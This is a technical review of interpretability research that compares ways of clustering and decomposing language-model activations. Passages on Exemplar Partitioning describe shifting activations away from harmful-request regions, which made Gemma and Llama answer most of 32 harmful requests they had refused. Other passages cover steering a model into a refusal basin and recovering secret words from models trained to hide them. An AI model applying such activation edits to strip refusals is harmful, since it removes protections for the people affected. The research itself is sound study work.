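Some regions are narrow and hold a single token or pattern, such as the word "National" in different contexts. Others are broad and cover a theme, such as film genres. As the number of regions increased, Gemma's regions became mostly narrow, while Llama's stayed mostly broad even with 32,000 regions. Variation within a region was more often syntactic in narrow regions and more often about meaning in broad ones.

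Some themes spread over several regions. For instance, happiness and surprise have separate regions within a larger group of neighbouring regions about emotions. Shafran and colleagues had a language model compare each of 670 regions with its three nearest neighbours. 61% of the regions shared a theme with at least one neighbour, but only 20% shared one with all three.

They also measured how much of each explanation people can read, weighting each part by its vector length. The mixtures scored 0.96 and the SAEs 0.29. These scores measure human readability, and I think the size of the gap is misleading. Activations share a large common offset from zero, which every centroid includes, so a readable centroid accounts for much of the mixtures' score. The standards also differed, since annotators judged a local offset by whether it put an activation among similar examples, while a language model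 judged SAE directions by whether their published descriptions fitted the context.

The mixtures reconstruct activations better than k-means, whose squared error is 1.3 to 1.5 times as large. Shafran and colleagues write that SAEs do better still in every setting, but their results include exceptions. At the later Gemma layer, the largest mixture had an error of 4.48 and the SAE 4.60. At the earlier Llama layer, the error was 0.004 for the mixture, 0.005 for k-means and 0.023 for the SAE. K-means reconstructs each activation from a single centroid, so it would be surprising if it were really so much better than a large SAE. There may be a problem with the SAE at that layer or with how it was applied.

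### Moving activations between and within regions

The mixture suggests two ways to intervene on an activation while the model runs. One moves it part of the way to a centroid, and the other shifts it along a region's loadings:

x → (1 − α)x + αμ_k

x → x + W_k v

The number α sets how far to move, and v sets the direction and size of the shift. In the film region, moving towards the centroid made words like "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom" more likely. Shifting along one loading favoured words about fantasy and role-playing games, and shifting along another favoured words about detectives and spies.

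Shafran and colleagues tested the parts more systematically on a benchmark for localization, which means finding the part of an activation that holds a particular variable. The test changes that part and checks whether the output changes as it should. In the RAVEL tasks, the variable is a fact about a place, such as its continent, and changing it should leave other facts about the place the same. In the multiple-choice task, MCQA, the variable is a pointer to the position of the right answer.

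| Model and task | PCA | SAE | Mixture | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
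| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the directions of greatest variance over all activations. DBM and DAS are supervised. DBM learns which coordinates to change, and DAS learns the directions themselves. The mixtures and SAEs also need labels at the end, to pick which of their parts to use.

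The mixtures beat the SAEs on all eight tasks, which is evidence from interventions. But the comparison isn't quite even, because Shafran and colleagues trained new mixtures on the benchmark's own activations, while the SAEs were trained on general text. These new mixtures had only 25 to 250 regions, so the result doesn't directly validate the thousands of regions that people found readable.

On RAVEL, a single factor analyzer, with one centroid and one subspace for all activations, did as well as the mixture. Using only the mixture's centroids also worked about as well. Both descriptions are good enough for RAVEL, so the results there don't show whether dividing the space into regions is better than treating it as a whole.

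The multiple-choice task looks more promising for local structure. On Gemma, accuracy fell from 80% to 39% with only the centroids, and to 35% with a single factor analyzer. Shafran and colleagues conclude that this task needs locality. But PCA, which has no regions, scored 78%. The single factor analyzer may have failed because it had only 25 or 50 dimensions. A global method with as many dimensions as the whole mixture would be a fairer comparison.

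They also tried steering, which means changing activations to push the model's text towards a concept. The model continued the words "I think that", and GPT-4o-mini scored each continuation for fluency and how well it fitted the concept. The mixtures roughly doubled the median SAE score on Gemma and beat it by about a third on Llama, with worse results at the earlier layer. The text was slightly less fluent on average. A supervised method called ReFT-r1 did better than all the unsupervised ones, as did telling the model which concept to discuss.

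Each unsupervised method steered towards its own concepts, so some of the gap could come from the mixtures having easier concepts. Still, moving the activation towards a centroid had a mean score of 0.24, compared with 0.12 for adding the centroid to the activation. Shafran and colleagues interpret this as evidence that centroids are locations. I'd put limited weight on it, because adding a raw centroid also adds the offset that all activations share a second time. Adding the difference between the centroid and the overall mean would test the idea better.

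### Exemplar Partitioning

Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, uses a much simpler procedure:

1. Subtract a fixed centre from each activation, which removes the common offset, and scale the result to length 1.
2. Find the nearest stored example, or exemplar, by the angle between the two vectors.
3. If it is within a set threshold, assign the activation to that exemplar's region. Otherwise store the activation as a new exemplar.
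4. Stop when a whole batch, typically of about 16,000 activations, produces no new exemplars.

The user chooses the threshold, and the data then determine the number of regions. The exemplars never move. Rumbelow found that using running means instead often produced huge regions that contained most of the data. The method needs about a thousandth as many tokens as a comparable SAE.

The regions depend on the order of the data, because whichever activation arrives first becomes the exemplar. Rumbelow rebuilt the partitions with five different orders and matched up the regions' means. The average cosine similarity between matched means was about 0.8 for the most stable fifth of regions, which tend to be large and tightly grouped, and about 0.6 for the least stable fifth.

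The main result is for detecting 500 concepts from the benchmark AxBench, which supplies short texts that do or don't contain each one. Rumbelow used some of the texts to pick the best region for each concept and the rest to test it. The regions' average AUROC was 0.937, compared with 0.911 for SAE directions picked in the same way and 0.946 for directions fitted to the labels. In the first version of *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (May 2026), the regions' score was 0.881, below the SAE's.

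This test measures whether regions correspond to concepts that people can name, not what the model uses. A classifier that only counts words and doesn't use the model scored 0.931. The test also scores a text by the cosine similarity between its activations and the region's mean, which treats the mean as a direction rather than using the region itself. The score fell to 0.832 when the exemplar replaced the mean.

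Rumbelow ran a causal test on refusal. In the versions of Gemma and Llama trained to follow instructions, nearly all harmful requests fell into regions containing only harmful requests, at the layers with the cleanest separation. Rumbelow then shifted activations at a middle layer away from the harmful regions and towards the benign ones. Before the shift, neither model answered any of 32 harmful requests. Afterwards, Gemma answered 28 and Llama answered 29. Removing the harmful part without adding the benign part had no effect in Gemma and a much smaller effect than the full shift in Llama. Removing random directions had no effect in either model.

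So something along those directions affects refusal. But the same edit was much weaker at the layers where harmful and benign requests separated most cleanly. There, the models answered only 22% and 16% of requests, so separation was a poor guide to where the edit would work. When the unedited models answered a harmful request, that request had almost always fallen in a harmful region. The regions seem to reflect what a request is about more than whether the model will refuse it. The edit also acts on the directions spanned by the regions' means, so its success isn't evidence that the models use the boundaries between regions.

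Another test used 21 models that other researchers had trained to give clues about a secret word without saying it. Rumbelow looked for regions that each retrained model's activations entered and the original model's didn't, then listed the vocabulary tokens closest to each region's mean. In 17 models, the secret word was among the top four tokens for at least one such region. Two more gave related words, such as "novels" for "book". The method is useful for finding hidden information, but Rumbelow knew the secret words when choosing which regions to report. An automatic rule that looked only at the two most promising regions succeeded in 13 models. The experiment didn't test whether the models use these regions when they give clues.

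The partition reconstructs activations poorly, as one would expect with so few regions. With 203 regions at a middle layer of Gemma, it explained about half the variance. Swapping one region's contribution is also a poor way to edit a single attribute, scoring only about 0.05 out of 1 for changing the intended fact on a version of RAVEL. Finer partitions keep more information. With 203 regions, a classifier given only how often a text's tokens fall in each region reached 82% of the accuracy of one given the full activations. With about 20,000 regions, it reached 90.5%.

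The partition and an SAE find mostly different things. At best, about one region in five had a close counterpart among the SAE's directions, judged by the tokens that scored highest on each.

### Recursive k-means on Qwen2.5-7B

Ordinary k-means can also give readable clusters in a larger model. An informal study took nearly 25 million activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, split a sample of them into 64 clusters, and then, in five rounds, split every cluster in two, ending with 2,048. One of the first 64 clusters contained nouns, which later splits separated into objects, spaces, concepts and groups of people. Three others contained the word "in", one after a verb, one in medical text and one at the start of a sentence. But the cluster of verbs split without any clear pattern.

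To measure readability, the study gave a second language model two sets of 20 text snippets. One set came from a single cluster, and the other had one snippet from each of 20 different clusters. The second model identified the single-cluster set about 97% of the time. In the test for an SAE with 65,536 directions, it was right about 79% of the time.

This comparison strongly favours the clusters. Each of the first 64 clusters had about 161,000 candidate snippets, and the test used the 20 closest to the centroid, or roughly the top 0.01%. Each SAE direction had about 39 candidates, so its 20 snippets included many on which it was only weakly active. A fair test would use the same fraction of candidates for both methods. Even then, the snippets might be coherent because of patterns in the text that almost any encoding would preserve.

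Another experiment replaced the activation of the last token in a prompt with one pointing towards a centroid. The model then continued a prompt ending in "import java" as if it had ended in "org", and a half-finished sentence as if it had just reached a full stop. These examples suggest that a centroid contains enough information to stand in for a token, but there are only two of them, with no success rate. The replacement also changes nearly everything about the activation at once, so, like the swap of whole centroids in the two-neuron example, it can't show which property the later layers respond to.

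### Several features in one region

The main objection to regions is that one region can hold several features. Rumbelow illustrates this with colour words. If colour contributes most to an activation, a coarse partition has one region per colour, with French and English words mixed together. A finer partition separates French words for red from English ones, and a still finer one separates those words by grammatical role, but none of these partitions has a single region for French.

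Rumbelow showed this in a small experiment that gave Gemma prompts with a number, a colour in brackets and a final colour, such as "40 (blue) red". The coarse partition had three regions, one for each final colour. A finer one had six, one for each ordered pair of colours. Neither had a region for the bracketed colour alone. With three regions, the second-nearest region matched the bracketed colour, so distances to other regions preserve some of what the nearest region leaves out. However, an activation can be near both the red and blue regions without being a sum of the two.

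Shafran and colleagues answer this by using directions to represent the variation inside each region. A region for red could have one loading for language and another for grammar, so the mixture wouldn't need a new region for every combination. This reply is good but limited, and the film example shows that local directions can separate readable subthemes.

It still doesn't recover French as a single feature. The red region and the blue region would each have their own language loading, and nothing in the mixture links the two. There is also no guarantee that any one loading corresponds to language, since only the subspace the loadings span is determined. One could look for loadings that recur across regions, but frequent recurrence would start to look like evidence for global directions. Shafran and colleagues report that a region's loadings often promote the same subthemes when applied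 to activations outside it. I suspect that many concepts are directions with some local variation, and that the amount of variation differs between concepts.

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) traced circles through activation space and measured how quickly the output of several later layers changed along them. Near a real activation the output changed slowly, so the layers partly cancelled small disturbances. The paper calls such an area a basin. Between two real activations there was usually a barrier where the output changed quickly. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance usually had no barrier between them, and barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of at least 0.938 in all three models tested.

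They then looked along a direction known to control refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct, and found one basin for refusing and another for complying. Moving a single token's activation into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. In another experiment, they steered the model along a direction from English to Chinese, adjusting the strength each time so that the activation landed in the Chinese basin. Compared with a fixed strength, this produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese ones.

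These basins are more likely to be regions that the model processes differently, because the later layers define them. K-means, mixtures of factor analyzers and Exemplar Partitioning could easily split one basin between regions or put several in the same region.

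## Whether clusters of activations are the model's own categories

If a network's later layers respond only to which cluster an activation is in, then replacing each activation with its cluster's centroid should not change the output, even on unfamiliar inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues found that it did change the output in the small transformers they tested.

### Replacing attention keys and queries with centroids

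The transformers had two layers and learned to continue strings of nested brackets, such as ([{}]). Each closing bracket has to match the most recent opening bracket that is still open. After ([{} the only closing bracket allowed is ], so the network has to skip the completed pair {} and find the [. It could do this by tracking depth, the number of brackets open at each point, and then finding the latest opening bracket at the current depth.

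Transformers look back at earlier tokens through attention. Each token i has a query vector qᵢ, and each token j that it can look at has a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ. The layer computes all three from the tokens' activations. Leaving out a constant that scales the scores, the weight that token i gives to token j is

wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ)

and the layer uses these weights to average the value vectors.

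Friedman and colleagues simplified the keys and queries either by replacing each one with its nearest k-means centroid or by using a low-rank projection, which keeps only the part of each vector that lies along a few directions of greatest variance. The centroids would make attention easy to read. With ten clusters of queries and ten of keys, there are only 100 possible scores, so a researcher could put them in a table and check whether, for example, queries at depth 3 score highest with opening brackets at depth 3.

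They then compared the simplified networks with the original on bracket structures that had occurred in training, on new structures, and on strings nested more deeply than any in training. The simplified networks matched the original more closely on familiar structures than on new or more deeply nested ones. In some cases the original completed the new strings correctly and the simplified version failed. So the centroids had left out something the original network used, and a researcher who checked only familiar strings could have missed this.

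The formula for attention suggests how this can happen. If q̂ and k̂ are the simplified vectors, the error in a score is

q·k − q̂·k̂ = (q − q̂)·k + q̂·(k − k̂)

K-means keeps the vectors q − q̂ and k − k̂ short on average over the data it was fitted to, but the error in the score also depends on their directions. The exponential in the softmax magnifies this error. If the gap between two scores is wrong by 2, the ratio between the two weights is wrong by a factor of e², or about 7.4. This can change the answer when the right bracket scores only slightly higher than the others, but does no harm when it scores much higher.

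Centroids have a further problem at greater depths. Suppose the queries for depths 1 to 10 lie in order along a line, with one centroid each. A query at depth 12 has no centroid, so it gets the one for depth 10, and the simplified network attends to a bracket two levels too shallow. The original network could use a query further along the line.

Another simplification, one-hot attention, gives all of a token's attention to whichever token has the highest score. Friedman and colleagues found a case where this version generalised better than the original. This may be partly because the original's attention is diluted as the number of tokens grows. If the correct bracket scores 5 higher than each of n other tokens, its weight is e⁵/(e⁵ + n), which is 94% when n is 10 and 60% when n is 100. One-hot attention gives it 100% in both cases. The one-hot version is still unfaithful, because anyone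 who studied it would wrongly expect the original network to succeed on some strings.

Friedman and colleagues also found a gap, though a weaker one, on a code-completion task. Both results come from small models trained on narrow tasks. They show that a close match on familiar inputs can hide a difference in mechanism, but not how large that difference would be in a current language model.

Average agreement may be even less informative in a large model. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* suggests that destroying 95% of GPT-4's circuits (the groups of weights that each do a particular job) might not change its output distribution much, because the remaining 5% could be enough to get many of the most common predictions roughly right. Bushnaq expects the same damage to affect the much smaller GPT-2 more. If this conjecture is right, an explanation could omit most of a large model's mechanism and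 still score well. A test at that scale would need to report agreement separately for rare and difficult predictions.

The gap in the bracket experiment also has two possible explanations. The original network may use differences within each cluster, in which case no set of this many categories would describe it. Or categories may be the right kind of description, but the training strings didn't supply the ones needed for new strings. Fitting the same number of centroids to a wider range of strings would help distinguish these explanations. If agreement recovered everywhere, the original clusters had poor coverage, but if it stayed low, the network would seem to be using differences within clusters.

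### Features that take up little variance

Harder inputs may depend on a small part of the activation, which a summary based on variance would drop first. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann propose this as a possible explanation of the bracket result. That paper first reported the experiment in which an easy feature took up over half of a layer's variance and a hard one about 5%.

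The network had 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, A. The hard feature used four others:

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

which is 1 when an odd number of the four inputs are 1. All the other inputs were noise. To measure how much variance a feature accounts for, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann predicted the activations from the feature's value by linear regression and calculated the fraction explained.

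They also checked that the network used both features. For each feature, they took the difference between the activation pattern when it is present and the pattern when it is absent, and added a multiple of this difference to the activation for every test input. A large enough shift along either feature's direction flipped every answer about that feature. Answers about the other feature didn't change, except when the shift along the hard feature's direction was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller shift. Its variance was therefore low because the network stored it on a smaller scale, and the output depended on it as fully as on the easy feature.

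Next, the researchers kept only the top principal components. With two components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one was at chance and stayed there until they kept at least four. When they removed the top components instead, accuracy on the hard feature held up better than accuracy on the easy one. When they trained networks on more easy features, the hard one moved to later components. t-SNE, a popular method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, showed the hard feature somewhat better when there was one easy feature, but it also obscured the hard feature once there were enough easy ones.

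K-means would probably have the same difficulty. With two clusters, splitting on the easy feature explains about 50% of the variance, while splitting on the hard one explains about 5%. Using four clusters might not separate every combination of the two features, because an unrelated direction could make a better second split than the hard feature. Splitting a bell-shaped distribution down the middle explains about 64% of its variance, so any unrelated direction with that shape and more than about 8% of the total variance would make a better second split.

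Part of the gap arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. To compute whether exactly one of X and Y is 1, it could check that at least one is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately for X without Y and Y without X. These methods produce different activation patterns, and the variance is spread over the parts of the computation. When Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained the network on the hard feature first and counted the variance for all patterns of its relevant inputs, the gap disappeared. So the network may use a lot of variance to compute a hard feature but little to represent the result, which is what the next layer needs.

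Rarity has a similar effect. A feature present in 10% of inputs took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them, although the network classified both perfectly. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because a signal that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.09 when p is 0.1. Rarer features are also learned later.

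The bias towards easy features has exceptions. Small networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, and a common training algorithm called Adam slightly favoured the hard feature. In one set of experiments on images, shape accounted for more variance than colour in a type of network called a ResNet, even though the network learned colour more easily. The feature that accounts for the most variance can also depend on the layer. In transformers trained to classify bracket strings, it was maximum nesting depth in the first half of the network and the simplest feature, the type of the first bracket, near the output. K-means could easily find different categories in these two places, even though the network as a whole computes the same thing.

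It is also unclear how far results from the matched design apply to ordinary networks. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann gave every feature its own output so that all of them mattered equally. They cite a study by Fel and colleagues of networks trained on a large collection of photographs, in which simpler features tended to matter more to the network's decisions, although complex ones still contributed. If that is typical, variance is a better guide to importance in practice than in this experiment, but it is still unreliable for any particular feature.

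Finding similar activation patterns in several networks doesn't show that the patterns are the models' own categories. Lampinen and colleagues describe a comparison of networks by the similarity structure of their activations. A network trained on both an easy and a hard feature closely resembled networks trained on only the easy feature and looked very different from those trained on only the hard one. In some cases, networks trained on hard tasks resembled networks trained on easier tasks more than they resembled other networks trained on the same hard tasks. A researcher who inferred a shared mechanism from these similarities would have been wrong.

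### The argument that clusters may belong to the data

So far the worry has been that clusters miss features the network uses. They may also contain features it doesn't use. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from an AI safety organisation, makes this case against every method that decomposes the activations of a single layer in isolation. It distinguishes two things that researchers might find:

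- Features of the activations help to describe the statistical structure of a layer. One could define them as the features that give the shortest description of its activations, measured in bits.
- Features of the model are the ones its computation is organised around. One could draw the whole model as a graph, with features as points and a line wherever one feature helps to compute another, and look for the features that make this graph simplest.

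The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. A layer's activations are a mathematical transformation of inputs drawn from a dataset, so their structure depends on the dataset as well as on the model.
2. A realistic dataset contains far more regularities than a model of limited size could learn to use.
3. The transformation will carry many of the unused regularities into the activations.
4. Methods such as k-means, principal component analysis and SAEs choose their parts by criteria that involve only the activations.
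5. So these methods are likely to return some structure that the model doesn't use, and to miss or misdivide some that it does.

The fourth step matters most, and two imaginary networks make it clearer. Both have the same early layers, so they produce identical activations h on every input. The later layers use only the property a in one network and only b in the other. K-means, or any other method that looks only at h, has to return the same parts for both networks, so if the parts are meant to be the features the later layers use, they can't be right for both. This argument generalizes the two-neuron (a, b) example.

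Training weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. The early and late layers of a real network learn together, so there is some reason to expect the early layers to make useful properties prominent. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* discusses the clearest case, a toy network whose only task is to compress a list of known features. Because the network does nothing else, the SAE's directions match its own. The directions may not match in a language model, which does a different task.

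Apollo Research supports the argument with four hypothetical cases. In the simplest, a model receives two numbers, x and y, and treats them as unrelated, but every point (x, y) in the data happens to lie on a complicated curve. The activations will show that curve or some distortion of it, and k-means would cut it into segments, although no part of the model's computation uses the relationship between x and y.

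Even when the model does use a curve, an SAE may divide it differently than the later layers do. An SAE with 500 directions might cover the curve with 500 short segments, while the later layers use only 100 directions, coarse in most places and very fine in a few that matter. Researchers can't tell from the activations where the fine divisions should go. Apollo Research reports that SAEs trained on the input to GPT-2 small's first layer do break a curve into segments. That curve represents each token's position in the text.

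*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows why a larger dictionary encourages this. It reports that SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 directions, trained on points around a circle, could slightly lower their loss by covering the circle with more directions, each active on a shorter arc. If only one direction can be active at a time, a simple calculation shows that four evenly spaced directions leave 18% of the squared length unexplained, eight leave 5%, and 24 leave about 0.6%. The number of arcs then reflects the size of the dictionary. The paper adds that using directions for the circle may leave fewer for rarer features.

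In the third case, a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four directions would give each combination its own direction, because the sparsity penalty favours fewer active directions and each object would then activate one, rather than one for colour and one for shape. Clusters of colour words that split by language have the same problem. Apollo Research accepts that SAEs sometimes find the separate features. When several colours and several shapes are present, listing every combination takes more active directions than listing the features, for example nine against six with three of each. But the sparser description is not necessarily the one the later layers use.

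In the last case, the method finds by-products of the computation. A layer with ten neurons approximates x² by adding up ten simple functions of x, each of which is zero up to some point and then rises in a straight line. The next layer uses only one weighted sum of the ten neurons, so the other nine directions don't affect it. Principal component analysis or an SAE would return several directions, probably none of them x². This is easy to see with ten neurons, but much harder in a layer with 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions using ten neurons each, because every neuron then takes part in 20 functions on average. The unused directions might even look meaningful, since each would be most active on inputs related to some real function.

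*Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability* describes earlier work on a small network that learned modular addition, in which a layer approximated a trigonometric integral. The neurons in such a layer make sense as parts of the approximation, and a researcher who grouped them by their activity alone could easily miss the integral they approximate together.

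A computation can also proceed without producing any prominent structure. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. An observer who clustered the encrypted intermediate values would learn almost nothing about the calculation. The example shows that computation isn't guaranteed to leave a visible pattern in activations, though nobody has suggested that ordinary training produces encryption.

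### Objections and replies

Some readers of the post found its cases plausible but too weak to support its title. One pointed out that a layer's activation contains all the information the model needs to make its prediction, which makes it a good place to start. Apollo Research replied that it had no conclusive argument and had chosen the words "may be" for that reason. The point about information is correct, but it doesn't resolve the case of the two networks with identical activations, because there too h contains everything that each network uses.

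Another objection is that a wrong division into parts can still be useful. If an SAE finds "red square" and "red circle" where the model uses "red", a researcher can add the effects of the two directions to recover the effect of red. On this view, the model doesn't have human concepts anyway, so researchers have to translate, and knowing which concepts are present would be a great advance even without the exact structure.

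Apollo Research answered that this defence would apply equally to individual neurons. Neuron values describe the activation with no error, and every feature of the model is some combination of neurons, yet nobody thinks that a list of neuron values explains a model. The task of a decomposition is to find the right combinations, and if that requires information about the later layers, then decomposing activations in isolation hasn't worked. The objector replied that SAE directions are at least easier to read than neurons, which is a real difference if they are as readable as people hope.

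The objector seems right about monitoring on familiar inputs and wrong about new ones. Suppose the SAE's training data contained no blue circles, so that it has directions only for blue squares, red squares and red circles. If the model adds separate vectors for colour and shape, then

blue circle = blue square + red circle − red square

Most SAEs don't allow negative coefficients, so they can't form this sum. But the model processes colour and shape separately, so it would handle a blue circle correctly. The explanation would therefore fail on new combinations, much as the centroids failed on new bracket structures.

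Other readers thought that interventions already solve the problem, since a researcher can add or remove a feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Apollo Research replied that it is often unclear how the model should behave after such a change, and that a direction close to the true one would also have an effect. If the cosine similarity between the two is 0.8, moving a distance t along the wrong direction moves the activation 0.8t along the right one, so pushing 25% harder produces the same change in the real feature. Steering with region centroids has the same weakness. The feature found might also be causally upstream of the features the model uses, so that changing it affects the output even though the model never represents it as a unit.

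How serious this is depends on what counts as a feature. *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability* notes that people usually mean a salient property of the input that the model represents and that researchers can manipulate to change the model's behaviour in sensible ways. Many SAE directions meet that standard. In a stricter sense, a feature is a basic unit of the model's computation, and the post claims that the only examples people can be sure of come from toy models trained on algorithmic tasks. A successful intervention can show that a direction is a feature in the first sense without showing whether it is one in the stricter sense.

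Bushnaq questions the assumption, made by most decompositions, that the model's features form a dictionary from which one can rebuild the activation. Suppose an activation stores an object's height and width, and later layers read height, width and their sum. The model then uses three features, but rebuilding the activation needs only two, and adding in the third would count the same information twice. Optimizing an SAE or a clustering for reconstruction therefore doesn't favor including the sum, however much the later layers depend on it.

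Using more of the network may help, but only if the method uses the right information. Transcoders predict a layer's output from its input through a sparse set of features, and crosscoders fit one sparse dictionary to several layers at once. A reader pointed out that both would fail if the data lie on a curve and a layer only rotates the space. The curve is present before and after the layer, so both methods would divide it into segments that the model never uses. Apollo Research agreed, and described the methods as steps in the right direction that, in their basic form, share several of the problems.

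If the output in the x² example is w · h, where h lists the ten neurons' activations and w lists the weights the next layer gives them, then the gradient of the output with respect to h is w for every input. A reader who experimented with this example pointed out that principal component analysis would find the direction that matters from these gradients, but not from the activations. This is harder when later layers are nonlinear, because the gradient changes from one input to another. Researchers who have tried to find sparse features from such gradients in other contexts describe the training as difficult and very sensitive to its settings.

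One reader gave a different argument for studying activations. A classifier that separates A from B may be safe or dangerous depending on what A and B are, and we can't learn what they are from its weights alone. This seems right, and it limits what any method based on weights could achieve by itself. It is a reason to look at real inputs and the activations they produce, but it doesn't show that these are enough to find the model's categories.

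### Tests that could separate the two cases

The disagreement suggests several experiments on which the two hypotheses make different predictions:

| Experiment | If the later layers use the clusters | If the clusters only reflect the data |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the property that separates two clusters | The output changes as the explanation predicts | The output stays the same |
| Swap in another activation from the same cluster | The output stays the same | The output changes whenever a property that matters differs within the cluster |
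| Use inputs in which the property no longer goes with its usual companions | The clusters still predict the output | The prediction gets worse |

The first experiment is the most direct, and Lampinen, Chan and Hermann ran a version of it when they flipped one feature's answers without affecting the other's. The experiment needs that check on other outputs, because without it a push along a nearby direction could pass the test. The size of the change also matters. A very large shift can move the activation somewhere no real input would, and how the later layers respond there is weak evidence of how they normally operate.

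The swap within a cluster is easier, since the replacement is a real activation and nobody has to decide what the cluster means. However, it can't detect clusters that are too fine, like the four in the (a, b) example, which swapping between clusters would reveal. Both kinds of swap should include unfamiliar inputs, because the bracket networks showed that good agreement on familiar inputs isn't enough.

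Comparing a trained network with an untrained one gives limited evidence about which patterns the trained model uses. In the experiment with easy and hard features, a linear classifier could read the easy feature from an untrained network's activations with at least 98% accuracy. The untrained network had learned nothing, so the structure came from the input, but the trained network still used that feature. A model may therefore use a pattern that existed before training, and the pattern's presence in the activations is not evidence for or against its use.

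Another easy check is to refit the clusters on a different dataset. Apollo Research notes that an SAE's features depend heavily on its training data, whereas the model's own features should stay the same whatever the dataset. Clusters that disappear when the data change are poor candidates for the model's own categories, but those that persist could still come from regularities common to both datasets, such as English grammar.

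*Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* proposes a test that uses the weights. Someone is given five real SAE features and five made-up ones with similar properties, and must use the model itself to tell which are which. Random guessing would have a 1 in 252 chance of sorting all ten correctly. The made-up features must have similar properties because otherwise a difference in variance could reveal which are real. Success would show that the model treats the real directions specially, but finding out what it does with them would require an intervention.

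Lampinen, Chan and Hermann chose the features before training the network, which gave them a large advantage in their interventions. A researcher who finds clusters in a language model first has to guess which property separates them. If changing that property has no effect, the guess may be wrong even though the later layers do use the clusters.

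## Grouping neurons by their connections and joint activity

Weights can distinguish two networks that produce the same activations but then use them differently, whereas clusters of activations can't. One method uses the weights to group neurons instead of inputs, putting neurons together when large weights connect them. Researchers hope that a trained network, like a machine, divides into parts they can study separately.

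### From weights to a graph

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) represents a network as a graph in which each neuron, including the inputs and outputs, is a point. A line joins two neurons in neighbouring layers, and its strength Aᵢⱼ is the absolute value of the weight between them. In the image networks, each point is instead a channel, a set of neurons that apply the same filter at different positions. The graph leaves out the signs of the weights, the constants added at each layer, and the data.

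A good grouping has strong lines inside the groups and weak lines between them. The normalised cut, or n-cut, measures this. Let dᵢ be the total strength of neuron i's lines, vol(X) the sum of dᵢ over a group X, and W(X, X̄) the total strength of the lines that leave X. For k groups,

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

Each term of the n-cut is the share of a group's line strength that leads out of the group, so dividing the n-cut by k gives the average share. Dividing by the volume discourages trivial answers such as a group of one neuron, which has the worst possible term, 1, because all of that neuron's lines lead out.

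Suppose a network has inputs x₁ and x₂, hidden neurons h₁ and h₂, and outputs y₁ and y₂. The weights x₁–h₁, h₁–y₁, x₂–h₂ and h₂–y₂ are all 4, and the other four, such as x₁–h₂, are all 1. If the groups are {x₁, h₁, y₁} and {x₂, h₂, y₂}, each has a volume of 5 + 10 + 5 = 20, and the weights between them total 4. The n-cut is 4/20 + 4/20 = 0.4, so on average 20% of a group's volume comes from connections to the other group. Swapping h₁ and h₂ between the groups raises the n-cut to 1.6.

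With hundreds of neurons there are too many groupings to check, and no fast method is known that always finds the best one. Spectral clustering finds a good one approximately:

1. Put the strengths in a matrix A and the totals dᵢ on the diagonal of a matrix D.
2. Find the k vectors u with the smallest values of λ that satisfy (D − A)u = λDu.
3. Describe each neuron by its k entries in these vectors.
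4. Run k-means on the descriptions.

This works because uᵀ(D − A)u equals the sum of Aᵢⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ)² over all lines. The sum is small when strongly connected neurons have similar entries, so k-means tends to put them in the same group. In the six-neuron example, the smallest λ is 0, and its vector has the same entry for every neuron. The next smallest is 0.4, and its vector is +1 on one group and −1 on the other, which gives the grouping above.

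The strength of a line is an imperfect measure of how much a connection matters. If a hidden neuron replaces negative numbers with zero, multiplying its incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change any output. Doing this to h₁ raises the n-cut of the same grouping from 0.4 to about 0.56, so two networks that compute the same function can differ in how modular they look.

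### Trained networks against their own shuffled weights

Any uneven set of weights will have some grouping that looks better than average, so a low n-cut has to be compared with a baseline. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an early paper later replaced by two others, compared each trained network with 320 copies whose weights were randomly shuffled within each layer. Shuffling keeps the same number of zeros and large weights and changes only their arrangement.

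The networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The researchers pruned them during the second half of training, until 90% of the weights were zero, and then split each network's neurons into four groups. They trained ten networks for each row of this table, on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and a greyscale version of the CIFAR-10 photographs. The last two columns show the n-cut divided by four.

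| Data | Dropout | More clusterable than all 320 copies | Strength leaving a group, trained | Strength leaving a group, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | No | 7 of 10 | 50% | 51% |
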